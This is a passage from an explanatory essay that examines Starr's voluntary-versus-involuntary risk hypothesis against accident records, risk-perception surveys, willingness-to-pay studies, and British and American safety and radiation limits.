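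None of this refutes Starr if he meant only to describe how people behave, mistakes included. But the mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses the record to infer what people value. Applying the record to something new raises a separate problem, because it requires an estimate of the new risk to compare with the accepted level, and experts can be overconfident in their estimates too. A committee that reviewed the large federal reactor safety study of 1975 said it was certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

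### Averages, and who is in them

If a country's electricity causes six deaths a year per million people, we can't infer from that rate how much people would pay to lower it to five. The sixth death might be very expensive to prevent, or a cheap switch that nobody has put on the market might prevent it. The average is the same in both cases, but only in the first is it much evidence of what people are willing to tolerate.

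Lederberg made this objection in his column when he wrote about paying for safe wiring in his own house. He argued that the marginal cost of such efforts is the real measure of the market in risk. If a householder pays $50 for a device that cuts his yearly chance of electrocution by one in a million, he has shown that this reduction is worth at least $50 to him. Such a purchase reveals preferences much better than a national death rate does, because it shows what somebody gave up for a known gain in safety. The buyer has to know the size of the gain, so the problem of information comes back. Purchases also can't show how much residents would pay for protection from a particular hazard if they cannot buy it.

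Averages also combine cases with very different risks. Lederberg asked where the boundaries of an activity lie when its costs and risks vary widely, as with cars and guns. An analyst could treat all knives as one activity or sort them by the length and sharpness of the blade. The average for "motor vehicles" includes both a sober commuter at noon and a drunk driver at two in the morning, and it may be a risk that neither of them has accepted.

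Voluntary and involuntary averages are also hard to compare because they cover different people. Hang-gliding statistics leave out everyone who decided the sport was too dangerous, while electric power reaches practically the whole population, including people who avoid risk. Even if each person applied the same standard to chosen and imposed risks, the chosen activities would look riskier, because the people most tolerant of risk would choose the most dangerous ones. A gap between the averages is therefore weak evidence that anyone judges the two kinds of risk by different standards.

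### Is an hour the right unit?

Starr measured risk per hour of exposure. People usually do voluntary things for short periods and live with involuntary risks all day, so dividing by hours widens the gap between the two groups regardless of people's attitudes to the risks.

On Starr's count of deaths, twelve days of skiing carry about 1.7 times the yearly risk of electric power, but about 240 times the hourly risk. The comparison mixes present-day skiing with electricity from the 1960s, but the two ratios differ only because the hours of exposure differ. Yearly risk can also mislead, because it makes a deadly sport look mild if people seldom do it.

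It is also not always clear what counts as an hour of exposure. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, taking ten minutes over each, smokes for a little over three hours. Counting only those hours makes the hourly risk about seven times higher than counting the whole day, which one could justify because the damage stays in the lungs. For electricity, one could count every hour or only the hours when people handle appliances, but the second measure would suit electrocution and not smoke from a power station. Each choice is defensible, and any of them can move a point on the chart further than doubling the benefit would under the voluntary line.

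### Which activities are involuntary?

Starr put driving and commercial aviation in the involuntary group, although people choose many of their drives and flights. If both move to the voluntary group, the involuntary group is left with electric power, which has one disputed benefit, and natural hazards, which have none, so it has too few points to fit a slope. If only aviation moves, driving and electric power are the only remaining activities with a benefit, and a straight line would fit those two points perfectly whatever their values.

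Reclassification would partly help Starr's case, however. Driving was by far the more dangerous of the two activities per hour, so moving it out of the involuntary group would make that group look safer. But the move would weaken his claim that both groups follow the same law at a fixed distance from each other.

In *Risk*, Fischhoff treats "voluntary" as a technical-sounding term with ethical values built into it. To call a commuter's drive voluntary, an analyst must decide how long a bus journey or how large a rent increase a person can reasonably bear to avoid it. Accident records don't show where that limit lies. Even if every entry were correct, two analysts with different views about commuting could report different ratios from the same data without either making an arithmetic error.

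### What is left of the result

The method has one real advantage, which Otway and Cohen mention before their criticisms. It uses decisions that people and societies actually made, without the artificiality of a laboratory. Someone who tells an interviewer that no risk of death is acceptable may still drive home, and that choice is evidence the interview cannot supply, even if it is hard to interpret.

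Otway and Cohen thanked Starr for comments on a draft, said that he had quite properly attached caveats to his results, and blamed the "elegant simplicity" of the mathematics for the excessive trust that others placed in them. They planned to keep using accident and spending records, but with many variables instead of one or two, and to use surveys as well. Lederberg was less patient with such studies, which he thought suffered from the syndrome of the only poker game in town, in which people play with shaky data and contrived models because they have nothing better. He accepted that this had its place, but "we had better not expect to win".

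Eleven years after Starr's paper, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was evidently still looking for a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1980 it published *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a critical guide to the various methods, which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues had written for it through Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure play an important part in whether people accept a risk, but they rejected the factor of a thousand. The accident data are at least compatible with their view. Hang-gliding's risk of 430 in a million a year is about 70 times that of electric power, even without measuring per hour of exposure, which would widen the gap. Moderate skiing is also voluntary, but its risk is less than twice that of electric power. The records perhaps support the claim that some people choose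 risks well above those they live with involuntarily, but they do not support a constant ratio. A safety rule that allowed volunteers a thousand times the public's risk would have no better basis in these records than one that allowed ten times.

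## Surveys and choice experiments on chosen and imposed risks

Accident records cannot show which risks people would have agreed to, so in the 1970s psychologists began asking people directly. Researchers call preferences stated in surveys or experiments "expressed preferences", to distinguish them from the "revealed preferences" that Starr inferred from deaths and spending.

The best-known early survey is *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, which Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published in 1978. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the work grew out of concern about the many assumptions in Starr's method. A survey needs fewer assumptions. For example, researchers don't have to assume that society finds the present death rate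 from cars acceptable, because participants can say that it is too high.

### How the 1978 survey worked

The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking, bicycles, pesticides, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some judged how much each one benefited society, and the rest judged the risk of dying from it. They ranked the 30, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an activity that seemed twice as risky as the least risky one got a 20. The instructions told people judging benefits to ignore the risks, and vice versa.

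Every participant then decided whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who thought it too high had to say how many times safer the activity should be. Finally, participants rated each activity on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it by skill or care, how well they understand it, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, how soon the harm follows, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

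Nobody in the survey named an acceptable level of risk. The researchers worked it out from two other answers:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ number of times safer the activity should be.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the survey with new participants. For example, participants gave motor vehicles an average risk score of 50 and on average wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. The safety average counted a participant who was content with the present risk as 1 and one who would have accepted twice the risk as 0.5.

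In 1978 the participants wanted more safety in half of their judgments, thought the risk was about right in 40 per cent, and thought it could be higher in only 10 per cent. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people roughly accept existing death rates. Slovic and colleagues take the gap between existing and acceptable risk as a sign that people are not satisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits.

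The survey gave some support to Starr's other claim, that people accept more risk from activities that benefit them more. The correlation between acceptable risk and perceived benefit was 0.42 among participants who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) These correlations are far too weak to establish a cube law.

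The results were less favourable to Starr's view that voluntariness is the main thing that determines how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Participants did not seem to consider involuntary activities noticeably riskier than voluntary ones, since the correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08. Slovic and colleagues conclude from this survey and later ones that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seem to affect what people accept.

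The wording of the question complicates these findings because the instructions said that an unacceptably high risk calls for serious action, such as a law to restrict the activity. Someone who thinks smoking is a terrible idea but the smoker's own business might therefore call its risk acceptable. The same person might call a much smaller risk from pesticides unacceptable because they think the government should regulate pesticides. The question measures both how much risk people will tolerate and what they want the government to do about it.

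### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $3 each for a task that took about 90 minutes. They dropped eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged the risks and 42 the benefits. The study used the same list of activities as in 1978 and nearly the same instructions.

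The order of the activities had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation between the two rankings of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. But the new participants were more satisfied with current levels of risk. They judged the risk to be about right in 66 per cent of cases and wanted more safety in only 26 per cent. Some of the activities had become safer since 1978, and the two samples also differed, so we can't tell how far attitudes had shifted.

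The table shows some of the 2013 results. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from the people who had judged risks and the second from those who had judged benefits.

| Activity | Involuntariness (1–7) | Benefit | Risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 21 | 29 | 12.1, 7.1 | 2.4, 4.0 |
| Hunting | 1.7 | 26 | 41 | 1.1, 0.9 | 36.0, 43.0 |
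| Handguns | 2.8 | 26 | 77 | 1.1, 1.0 | 67.7, 73.6 |
| Police work | 2.8 | 61 | 54 | 12.4, 14.7 | 4.4, 3.7 |
| Electric power | 4.2 | 86 | 33 | 1.1, 1.2 | 30.6, 28.8 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 32 | 31 | 0.7, 1.1 | 44.5, 29.5 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 58 | 64 | 2.5, 2.7 | 25.5, 24.1 |

Participants rated skiing the most voluntary of the 30 activities and nuclear power the least. Yet they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and nuclear power only about 2.5 times safer. The acceptable risk of skiing was about a tenth that of nuclear power in one group and a sixth in the other.

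Treating the benefit scores as Starr's dollars allows a rough comparison with his rule. Nuclear power's benefit is 2.76 times skiing's, and the cube of 2.76 is about 21. Starr's rule would therefore make the acceptable risk of skiing 1,000 ÷ 21, or nearly 50, times that of nuclear power. The participants' answers went in the opposite direction.

Hunting and pesticides are a fairer comparison because their benefit scores are close. The acceptable risk of hunting was 0.8 times that of pesticides in one group and 1.5 times in the other. Among the people who had judged risks, the widest gap between any two items on the list was only 28-fold. It was between skiing and handguns, which are both on the voluntary side of the scale.

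### How far to trust these numbers

The skiing figure of 12.1 is very strange. Fox-Glassman and Weber averaged the answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. This limits the effect of a few huge numbers. If half of the participants had been content with skiing as it was, the other half would have had to ask for it to be 146 times safer on average to produce a mean of 12.1. One careless person can't explain the figure, because in a group of 33, a single answer of one million would raise the mean by a factor of only about 1.5.

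The handgun results are just as odd. Participants, among whom Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one, gave handguns the highest risk score of all, but on average asked for almost no reduction in that risk. In 1978 people had wanted the biggest reductions for the activities they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75. By 2013 this relationship had disappeared. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest the reason may be that scientists now seem to understand the risks of all 30 activities very well. A clerical error that matched some answers to the wrong activities would have the same effect, but that is only a guess. Either way, it would be unwise to conclude from these results that Americans demand more safety from skiing than from nuclear power.

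Even without these oddities, ratios between the scores would mean little. Participants could use any number from 10 upwards, and the highest average risk score was 250 in 1978 but 77 in 2013, although the rankings were much the same. Because the top score can differ threefold between groups that agree on the order, researchers cannot use the scores to tell a ratio of 10 from a ratio of 1,000.

People's risk estimates also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Another group learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, which is less than one-sixtieth of the first group's estimate.

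The surveys also used different units from Starr's. He measured risk per hour for each person exposed, and benefit per person. The survey participants judged the benefit to society over a year, and probably thought about risk in a similar way. A sport with few participants can look harmless on that measure even if it is extremely dangerous to the people who do it. So the surveys don't refute the factor of a thousand as Starr defined it, but they don't support it either.

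### Voluntariness comes with other traits

Even if a better survey found that people demand far more safety from nuclear power than from skiing, it would not show that voluntariness was the reason. In the 2013 ratings of 30 activities, nuclear power was the least voluntary, but it was also the least controllable, the newest, the most dreaded and the most likely to be fatal when something went wrong. It came a close second to commercial aviation for killing many people at once. Skiers choose their risk, but they also have some control over it, and most ski accidents do not kill many people at once.

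Across all 30 activities, Fox-Glassman and Weber found a correlation of 0.80 between involuntary exposure and lack of control. Involuntary activities also tended to be new (0.71) and poorly understood by the people exposed to them (0.64). The links with dread and catastrophe were weaker, at 0.39 each, and not statistically significant. But lack of control was closely linked to both dread (0.70) and catastrophe (0.63), so the traits overlap a great deal.

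Statisticians call this problem confounding. When two traits nearly always occur together, few real hazards can show which of them people care about. The usual remedy is multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, but it works badly when the traits are this closely correlated. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's regression, each step towards "involuntary" adds 10.2 points of perceived risk, and each step towards "controllable" adds 14.7, which would mean that people see a hazard as riskier the better they can control it. Since involuntary hazards are usually uncontrollable, the two estimates mostly cancel out, and neither is believable as the effect of one trait alone.

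In the same data, perceived benefit was also correlated with voluntariness, rising by 15.6 points with each step towards "involuntary". Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that a society is more likely to impose a risky technology on its members if the technology is very useful. Electric power, for example, had the highest benefit score and is hard to avoid. If a comparison ignores benefit, people might therefore appear to tolerate imposed risks quite readily, even if they dislike having those risks imposed on them.

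Researchers have used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions behind these correlated ratings. The nine traits reduce to two dimensions, which are roughly how unfamiliar and poorly understood a hazard is, and how much dread it arouses. Voluntariness was not a separate dimension in either survey. In 1978 it fell almost entirely under unfamiliarity, and in 2013 it was split about equally between unfamiliarity and dread. Voluntariness is a poor candidate for a constant of human behaviour if its position can change this much between two small surveys.

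### Is it really catastrophe that people mind?

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein proposed an explanation in another 1980 chapter. According to *Facts and Fears*, an unsigned online summary of it, they thought that people may demand stricter standards for involuntary hazards because these hazards often have other features, above all the potential for catastrophe, rather than because they are involuntary. On this view, Starr noticed a real difference between voluntary and involuntary hazards but gave the wrong reason for it.

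Their best example is nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* describes how ordinary people estimated the deaths it would cause in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The federal reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Expectations of disaster seemed to explain much or all of the difference between how risky people thought nuclear power was and how many deaths they expected from it in an average year.

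The same article reports that ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of League members and students almost perfectly, so voluntariness could add very little to the prediction. However, these were judgments of how risky things are, and a person may consider two hazards equally risky but still object to one because nobody asked her permission.

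X-rays, like nuclear power, expose people to radiation, but Slovic and colleagues note that people do not dread diagnostic X-rays and often underestimate their risk. They suspect that people view nuclear power more negatively because they associate it with nuclear weapons. But participants in *Rating the Risks* also saw X-rays as more voluntary than nuclear power, so several traits differ at once, as they do in the comparison between skiing and reactors.

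Comparing people's opinions of a single hazard can reduce the confounding. If involuntariness itself makes a risk seem worse, people who think that pesticides are forced on them should find pesticides riskier than other people do. Slovic and colleagues tested this for each of the 30 hazards by reanalyzing the answers of 95 laypeople, and found almost no relationship. The correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk exceeded 0.30 only for pesticides, where it was 0.32. Ratings of how deadly an accident would be were more closely related to perceived risk, with correlations of 0.20 or more for 22 of the 30 hazards. Dread reached that level for 13.

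This is evidence, though not very strong, against a large effect of involuntariness. People use rating scales differently, which adds noise, and if everyone in a group agrees that nuclear power is involuntary, their ratings can't show whether that belief matters. Gardner and colleagues, whose 1982 study Slovic and colleagues cite, tried harder to find people who disagreed. Their 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. For nuclear power, the researchers found many of the same relationships between traits and perceived risk that comparisons between hazards had shown.

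Slovic and colleagues also proposed a design that would separate the traits properly. Researchers would invent hazards, combining the traits so that no two were correlated. For example, they might describe a chosen hazard and an imposed one that both kill people one at a time, with equal deaths, benefits and opportunities for control. Two more descriptions would match these, except that each hazard could kill hundreds at once. If people accepted the same risk from the chosen and imposed versions, involuntariness by itself would not matter to them.

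Some combinations would be hard to believe. A person who can completely control an imposed risk can presumably avoid it, so it is hardly imposed. Part of what people dislike about imposition may be the lack of control, so removing control from the comparison would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

The distinction still matters to someone writing a safety rule. If catastrophe is what people mind, they would want a strict limit for a cruise ship full of willing passengers and might not want one for a neighbour's bonfire. If they mind having risks imposed on them, these preferences would be reversed.

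### Paying to prevent deaths

Economists ask people to make trade-offs, because a trade-off forces them to give something up and a rating scale doesn't. In most of these studies, participants say how much they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or compare programmes that would prevent deaths from different causes.

The usual summary of the answers is the value of preventing a fatality. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain it with an example. Suppose that a road improvement lowers each person's chance of death in the coming year by 1 in 100,000, and that it affects 100,000 people. On average it will prevent one death. If each of them would pay £20 for it, the group would pay

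£20 × 100,000 = £2 million

to prevent one death among them. The £2 million is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person's life, or what anyone would accept to die. It adds up many small payments for many small reductions in risk.

If people dislike imposed risks more than chosen ones, they should be willing to pay more to reduce them. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, studied this for the London Underground. Their results suggested that preventing a death there should be valued substantially more highly than preventing one on the roads. They attributed the whole difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility. The possibility of a large accident apparently contributed nothing, although many people had assumed it was the reason for spending more on railways.

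This is better evidence that voluntariness matters than anything in the rating surveys, but it does not isolate the effect of voluntariness. Drivers also have more control than passengers and bear more of the blame if they drive badly, and the premium reflects all of these differences together.

The result also conflicts with Slovic's suggestion that catastrophe is what people really mind. The conflict may be only partial, because the worst underground railway accident that someone imagines is far smaller than the nuclear disasters that people described to the psychologists, and because paying for safety is a different task from rating how frightening a hazard is.

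Slovic's own group had found that a death toll alone explains little about how people respond to an accident. They asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents, which differed in how many people died and in how much they revealed about future danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little about the danger of other buses, for instance, while a badly designed steering system in a new car could affect every car of that model. Slovic and colleagues report that the number of deaths was closely related to how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause. But the effort the women thought people should put into investigating the accident and preventing another depended on how much it revealed about future danger, and was unrelated to the number of deaths.

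In Britain, the question of whether some deaths deserve a higher value affected spending. In 1995, HSE, the transport department, the Home Office and the Treasury jointly paid for research to update the value for road deaths and to estimate values relative to it for deaths on railways, in fires at home and in fires in public places. HSE also commissioned three studies, which Loomes, Robinson and colleagues describe in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*. They first list earlier work, including a 1992 study by McDaniels, Kamlet and Fischer, showing that people fear some causes of early death considerably more than others. However, people who fear one cause of death more than another are not necessarily willing to let more people die of the other.

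Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) examined that difference in two studies of how people set priorities between safety programmes. They deliberately gave the second sample an above-average share of regular rail users, who had more reason than most to care about railway deaths. The feelings about risk that psychologists had described did affect people's priorities, but they affected the trade-offs between preventing deaths from different hazards a good deal less than existing public policy implied.

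The finding suggests how the rating surveys and the trading studies can both be right. Someone may sincerely say that she dreads a train crash far more than a car crash. But if she has to choose between a programme that saves ten rail passengers and one that saves fifteen drivers, the five extra lives become hard to ignore. Her dread might justify giving some extra weight to rail deaths, but nowhere near enough to treat one passenger's death as equal to the deaths of a thousand drivers.

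Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, came closer to separating chosen from imposed risk by comparing only railway deaths, which removes many of the differences between trains and cars. They ran one survey face to face and another on the internet. Respondents valued preventing deaths that involved a failure of the rail system more than preventing deaths that resulted from an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

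Even so, responsibility is not quite the same as choice. A man killed while taking a short cut across the tracks chose his risk, but he also did something foolish and probably illegal, and some respondents may have felt that he deserved less help. A commuter killed when a signal fails chose to take the train, though not to ride past a broken signal. Respondents who place a premium on her life could be judging fault, and the premium might shrink if she were compared with someone who took a voluntary risk that nobody disapproved of.

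### How steady the answers are

Survey answers about how much people would pay for safety are also noisy. In a 1982 British survey, interviewers asked a national sample about paying for a safety feature for their car, and obtained 1,103 usable questionnaires. The figures that Jones-Lee and Spackman report imply that people would pay about £44 on average to cut their yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000, and about £61 to cut it by 5 in 100,000. The larger reduction would prevent two and a half times as many deaths, but people offered less than one and a half times as much money for it. Excluding those who offered nothing, more than a third of the sample gave the same amount for both.

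This can make a premium appear where none exists. On those averages, for the same driver in the same car, the value of preventing a death is £2.21 million if the researcher asks about the small reduction in risk and £1.21 million if he asks about the large one, a difference of 83 per cent. If one survey offered people a small reduction in rail risk and another a large reduction in road risk, preventing a railway death could appear to be worth 83 per cent more than preventing a road death, even if nobody cared how they died.

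To try to fix the problem, researchers in the government-funded work of 1995 and 1996 had participants discuss safety in small groups before their interviews and return afterwards to reconsider the results. Their answers still did not respond properly to the size of the benefit. When the team asked about preventing a stated number of deaths instead of lowering a personal risk, the problem became somewhat worse. Jones-Lee and Spackman also report serious doubts about a 2007 internet survey on rail injuries, especially where the questions were complex. These doubts are a reason to put more weight on face-to-face interviews, and another reason to be careful with Fox-Glassman and Weber's online replication.

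Comparing hazards directly avoids some of this, because a respondent weighing ten rail deaths against fifteen road deaths sees both numbers at once. But a measured premium of a few tens of per cent is still only approximate.

### A premium is not a ratio of accepted risks

A willingness-to-pay premium measures how much more people would pay to remove a small amount of imposed risk than to remove the same amount of chosen risk. Starr's ratio compares the total imposed and chosen risks people tolerate for the same benefit. The two are related, but one can be large when the other is small.

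In the simplest case they are equal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people value preventing a death at £2 million when the risk is chosen and £3 million when it is imposed, a premium of 50 per cent. An activity worth £20 a year to each person would then be worth a chosen risk of up to

£20 ÷ £2,000,000 = 10 in a million

and an imposed risk of up to

£20 ÷ £3,000,000 = 6.7 in a million.

The accepted risks differ by a factor of 1.5, as do the values people place on preventing a death. For the risks to differ by a factor of a thousand by this calculation, people would have to value preventing an imposed death at £2 billion.

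This calculation assumes that the risk people accept rises in proportion to the benefit. Under Starr's cube law, the same premium would correspond to a ratio of about 3.4 (the cube of 1.5). A ratio of 1,000 would still require people to value preventing an imposed death ten times as highly as preventing a chosen one.

Differences in the cost of safety can also make the ratio between two groups' death rates much larger than the premium on imposed risk. Suppose again that preventing a death is worth £2 million for skiers and £3 million for the neighbours of a chemical plant, and that both groups start with a risk of death of 100 in a million a year. A new valve would cut the neighbours' risk to 1 in a million, at a cost of £1 million per death prevented. Padding every tree on the mountain would do the same for the skiers, but at £50 million per death prevented. Only the valve is worth buying,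 so the skiers are left with a hundred times the neighbours' risk. Both decisions would be the same without the 50 per cent premium. Someone who looked only at the death rates might wrongly conclude that society values preventing a neighbour's death a hundred times as much as preventing a skier's.

An average payment also leaves out people who will not trade. In a 1997 study of road injuries, interviewers asked 167 people to imagine an injury that would keep them in hospital for two weeks and take eighteen months to heal. They then asked how much extra risk of death each person would accept for a treatment that cured it within days. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that sixteen would accept none. The researchers had to exclude these people from the mean, because refusing any risk implies an infinite value. They would have to exclude a resident who would not accept a neighbouring plant's risk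 for any sum for the same reason.

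## Safety rules: limits for participants and limits for the public

Researchers can exclude people who refuse every risk when they calculate an average, but a regulator has to set a limit that covers those people too. One way to do this is what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, which assumes that everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often leads to a maximum level of risk to which any individual may be exposed. If further measures cannot bring the risk below that maximum, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

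Many safety rules set two limits, one for participants and a stricter one for the public. Dividing the participant limit by the public limit gives a ratio that an institution has adopted, unlike ratios estimated from accident records or surveys.

### Workers and the public in Britain

Under HSE's tolerability limits, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, a tenfold difference. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, repeats these figures in a consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

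HSE says it sets a stricter limit for the public because others impose the risk on them. But the figures also partly reflect the accident record, since ONR notes that the framework was based on actual industrial information. Because the limits partly follow what industries were already achieving, they do not independently confirm the kind of data Starr used.

The tenfold difference also matters less in practice than it appears to. ONR's risk framework has no legal status. The binding duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect both their employees and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a factory's neighbour bears a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, and a cheap valve would cut it to 1 in 200,000, the owner still has to fit the valve. The owner has the same duty to workers inside the factory, with no tenfold difference.

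### Radiation doses

Radiation limits do have the force of law. Regulators express them in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that allows for the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, regulations that came into force in January 2000 cut the annual limit from 50 mSv to 20 mSv for adult employees and from 5 mSv to 1 mSv for members of the public. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, now in force, kept the lower limits.

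The ratio thus doubled from 10 to 20. Scientists had raised their estimates of the cancer risk, and regulators lowered both limits, the public's by more. Nobody supposes that British objections to imposed radiation had suddenly doubled too. American regulations of 1991 set limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, a ratio of 50. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, to reconsider its radiation limits.) American and British reactor technicians choose their jobs in much the same sense, so choice cannot explain why the American ratio was two and a half times the British ratio.

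A common estimate is that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. On that estimate, a year at the British limits adds

worker: 0.020 × 0.05 = 1 in 1,000

member of the public: 0.001 × 0.05 = 1 in 20,000.

The worker's figure matches HSE's limit, and the public's is half of HSE's.

In the 1960s, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations most countries follow, gave several reasons for protecting the public more strictly than radiation workers. The public includes children, who may be more sensitive to radiation and may be exposed for their whole lives. Members of the public have not chosen the exposure and may gain nothing from it. Nobody selects them for radiation work or monitors their doses, and they already bear the risks of their own jobs. ICRP did not say how much of the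 difference between the limits was due to the lack of choice.

Most of the radiation that people receive is outside these limits. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, complains of a "double standard" in which regulators do not control doses from food, the environment and airline flights, but regulate planned human-made exposure however small it is. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but its point about the pattern is fair. The average British resident receives about 2 mSv a year from natural sources, twice the public limit. Natural radiation is involuntary and the dose from a holiday flight is voluntary, but neither counts towards the limit, which covers exposure that an operator causes and could reduce.

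### What a nuclear plant may impose on its neighbours

ONR's draft gives the public-facility standard as two levels. An installation above the "basic safety level" poses an unacceptable risk. An old plant above that level may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement can be made in the short term, and inspectors should also seek a clear plan for reducing the risk. Otherwise ONR considers closing the plant or restricting its work. Below the "regulatory focus level", inspectors only check that the risk estimate is credible.

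For the risk of death from radiation accidents, the basic safety level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the regulatory focus level is 1 in a million a year. Both apply to any person "on or off the site", so the ratio between the limits for workers and neighbours is 1. HSE's overall limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year, but it covers every danger of the job, including falls and electrocution, and ONR allows radiation accidents only a tenth of it. For neighbours, 1 in 10,000 a year is HSE's entire limit.

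To estimate the imagined neighbour's risk, an analyst follows the accident to a particular spot outside the fence. In a made-up example, a reactor has a serious release once in 10,000 years, the wind blows towards the house a tenth of the time, and the resident then receives 1,000 mSv. Using the same 5 per cent as before, the yearly risk of death is

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 million.

That risk is below the level at which inspectors stop pressing for safety improvements, even though the chance of a release is 1 in 10,000. The result depends on where the analyst assumes the hypothetical person is, and ONR calls this location a critical feature of the analysis.

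ONR therefore also limits how often accidents may cause doses of a given size. At the basic safety level, accidents that give someone off the site 0.1–1 mSv may happen once a year. The permitted frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in dose, to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 mSv. The dose bands for people on the site have different edges, so the ratio between the on-site and off-site limits depends on the dose. At 50 mSv, the permitted frequency is once in 100 years for both groups. At 150 mSv, it is still once in 100 years for people on the site, but once in 1,000 years for people off it. The off-site limit is also stricter because it covers all the accidents at a facility together, while the on-site limit covers each accident separately.

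For normal operation, the draft distinguishes between neighbours and staff who do not work with radiation. In the accompanying consultation paper, ONR (2026) proposes to stop pressing for improvement when a neighbour's dose is below 0.1 mSv a year, up from 0.02 mSv, or when such an employee's dose is below 0.5 mSv a year, up from 0.1 mSv. The level for these employees is five times the level for neighbours in both the old and new versions. By the arithmetic used above, the old level for neighbours corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million, which matches HSE's "broadly acceptable" line, and the new one corresponds to 5 in a million. This conversion assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which scientists dispute.

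The draft would replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), and the numbers may change again. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, must define what risk the country tolerates. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review the tolerability framework's use in the nuclear industry. The panel was due to report by June, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, but in late July ONR was still waiting for its findings. ONR planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year.

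### The American safety goals

The NRC's stated aim in its 1986 safety goals was that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

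Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year around that time, and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals come to

accidents: 5 in 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.5 in a million

cancer: 2 in 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in a million.

Both American figures are close to Britain's "broadly acceptable" level and far below its limit of 1 in 10,000. But they are goals for an average neighbour, while the British figures are for a person in a particular, usually unfavourable, position. A plant could meet the American goal even if a family in the nearest house faced several times the average risk.

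The goal of keeping plant risk to 0.1 per cent of everyday risk compares one source of danger with all the others, chosen or not. The everyday accidents include house fires and pedestrians hit by cars as well as falls from cliffs. The goal therefore contains no voluntary–involuntary ratio, although someone could easily mistake its factor of a thousand for support for Starr.

Tying the goal to everyday risk also has the strange effect of letting a plant impose more risk when people become more likely to die in other accidents. About 220,000 Americans died in accidents in 2023, many of them from drug overdoses, a rate of about 6.6 in 10,000. Taken literally, the goal would now allow a plant to impose about a third more risk than in 1986.

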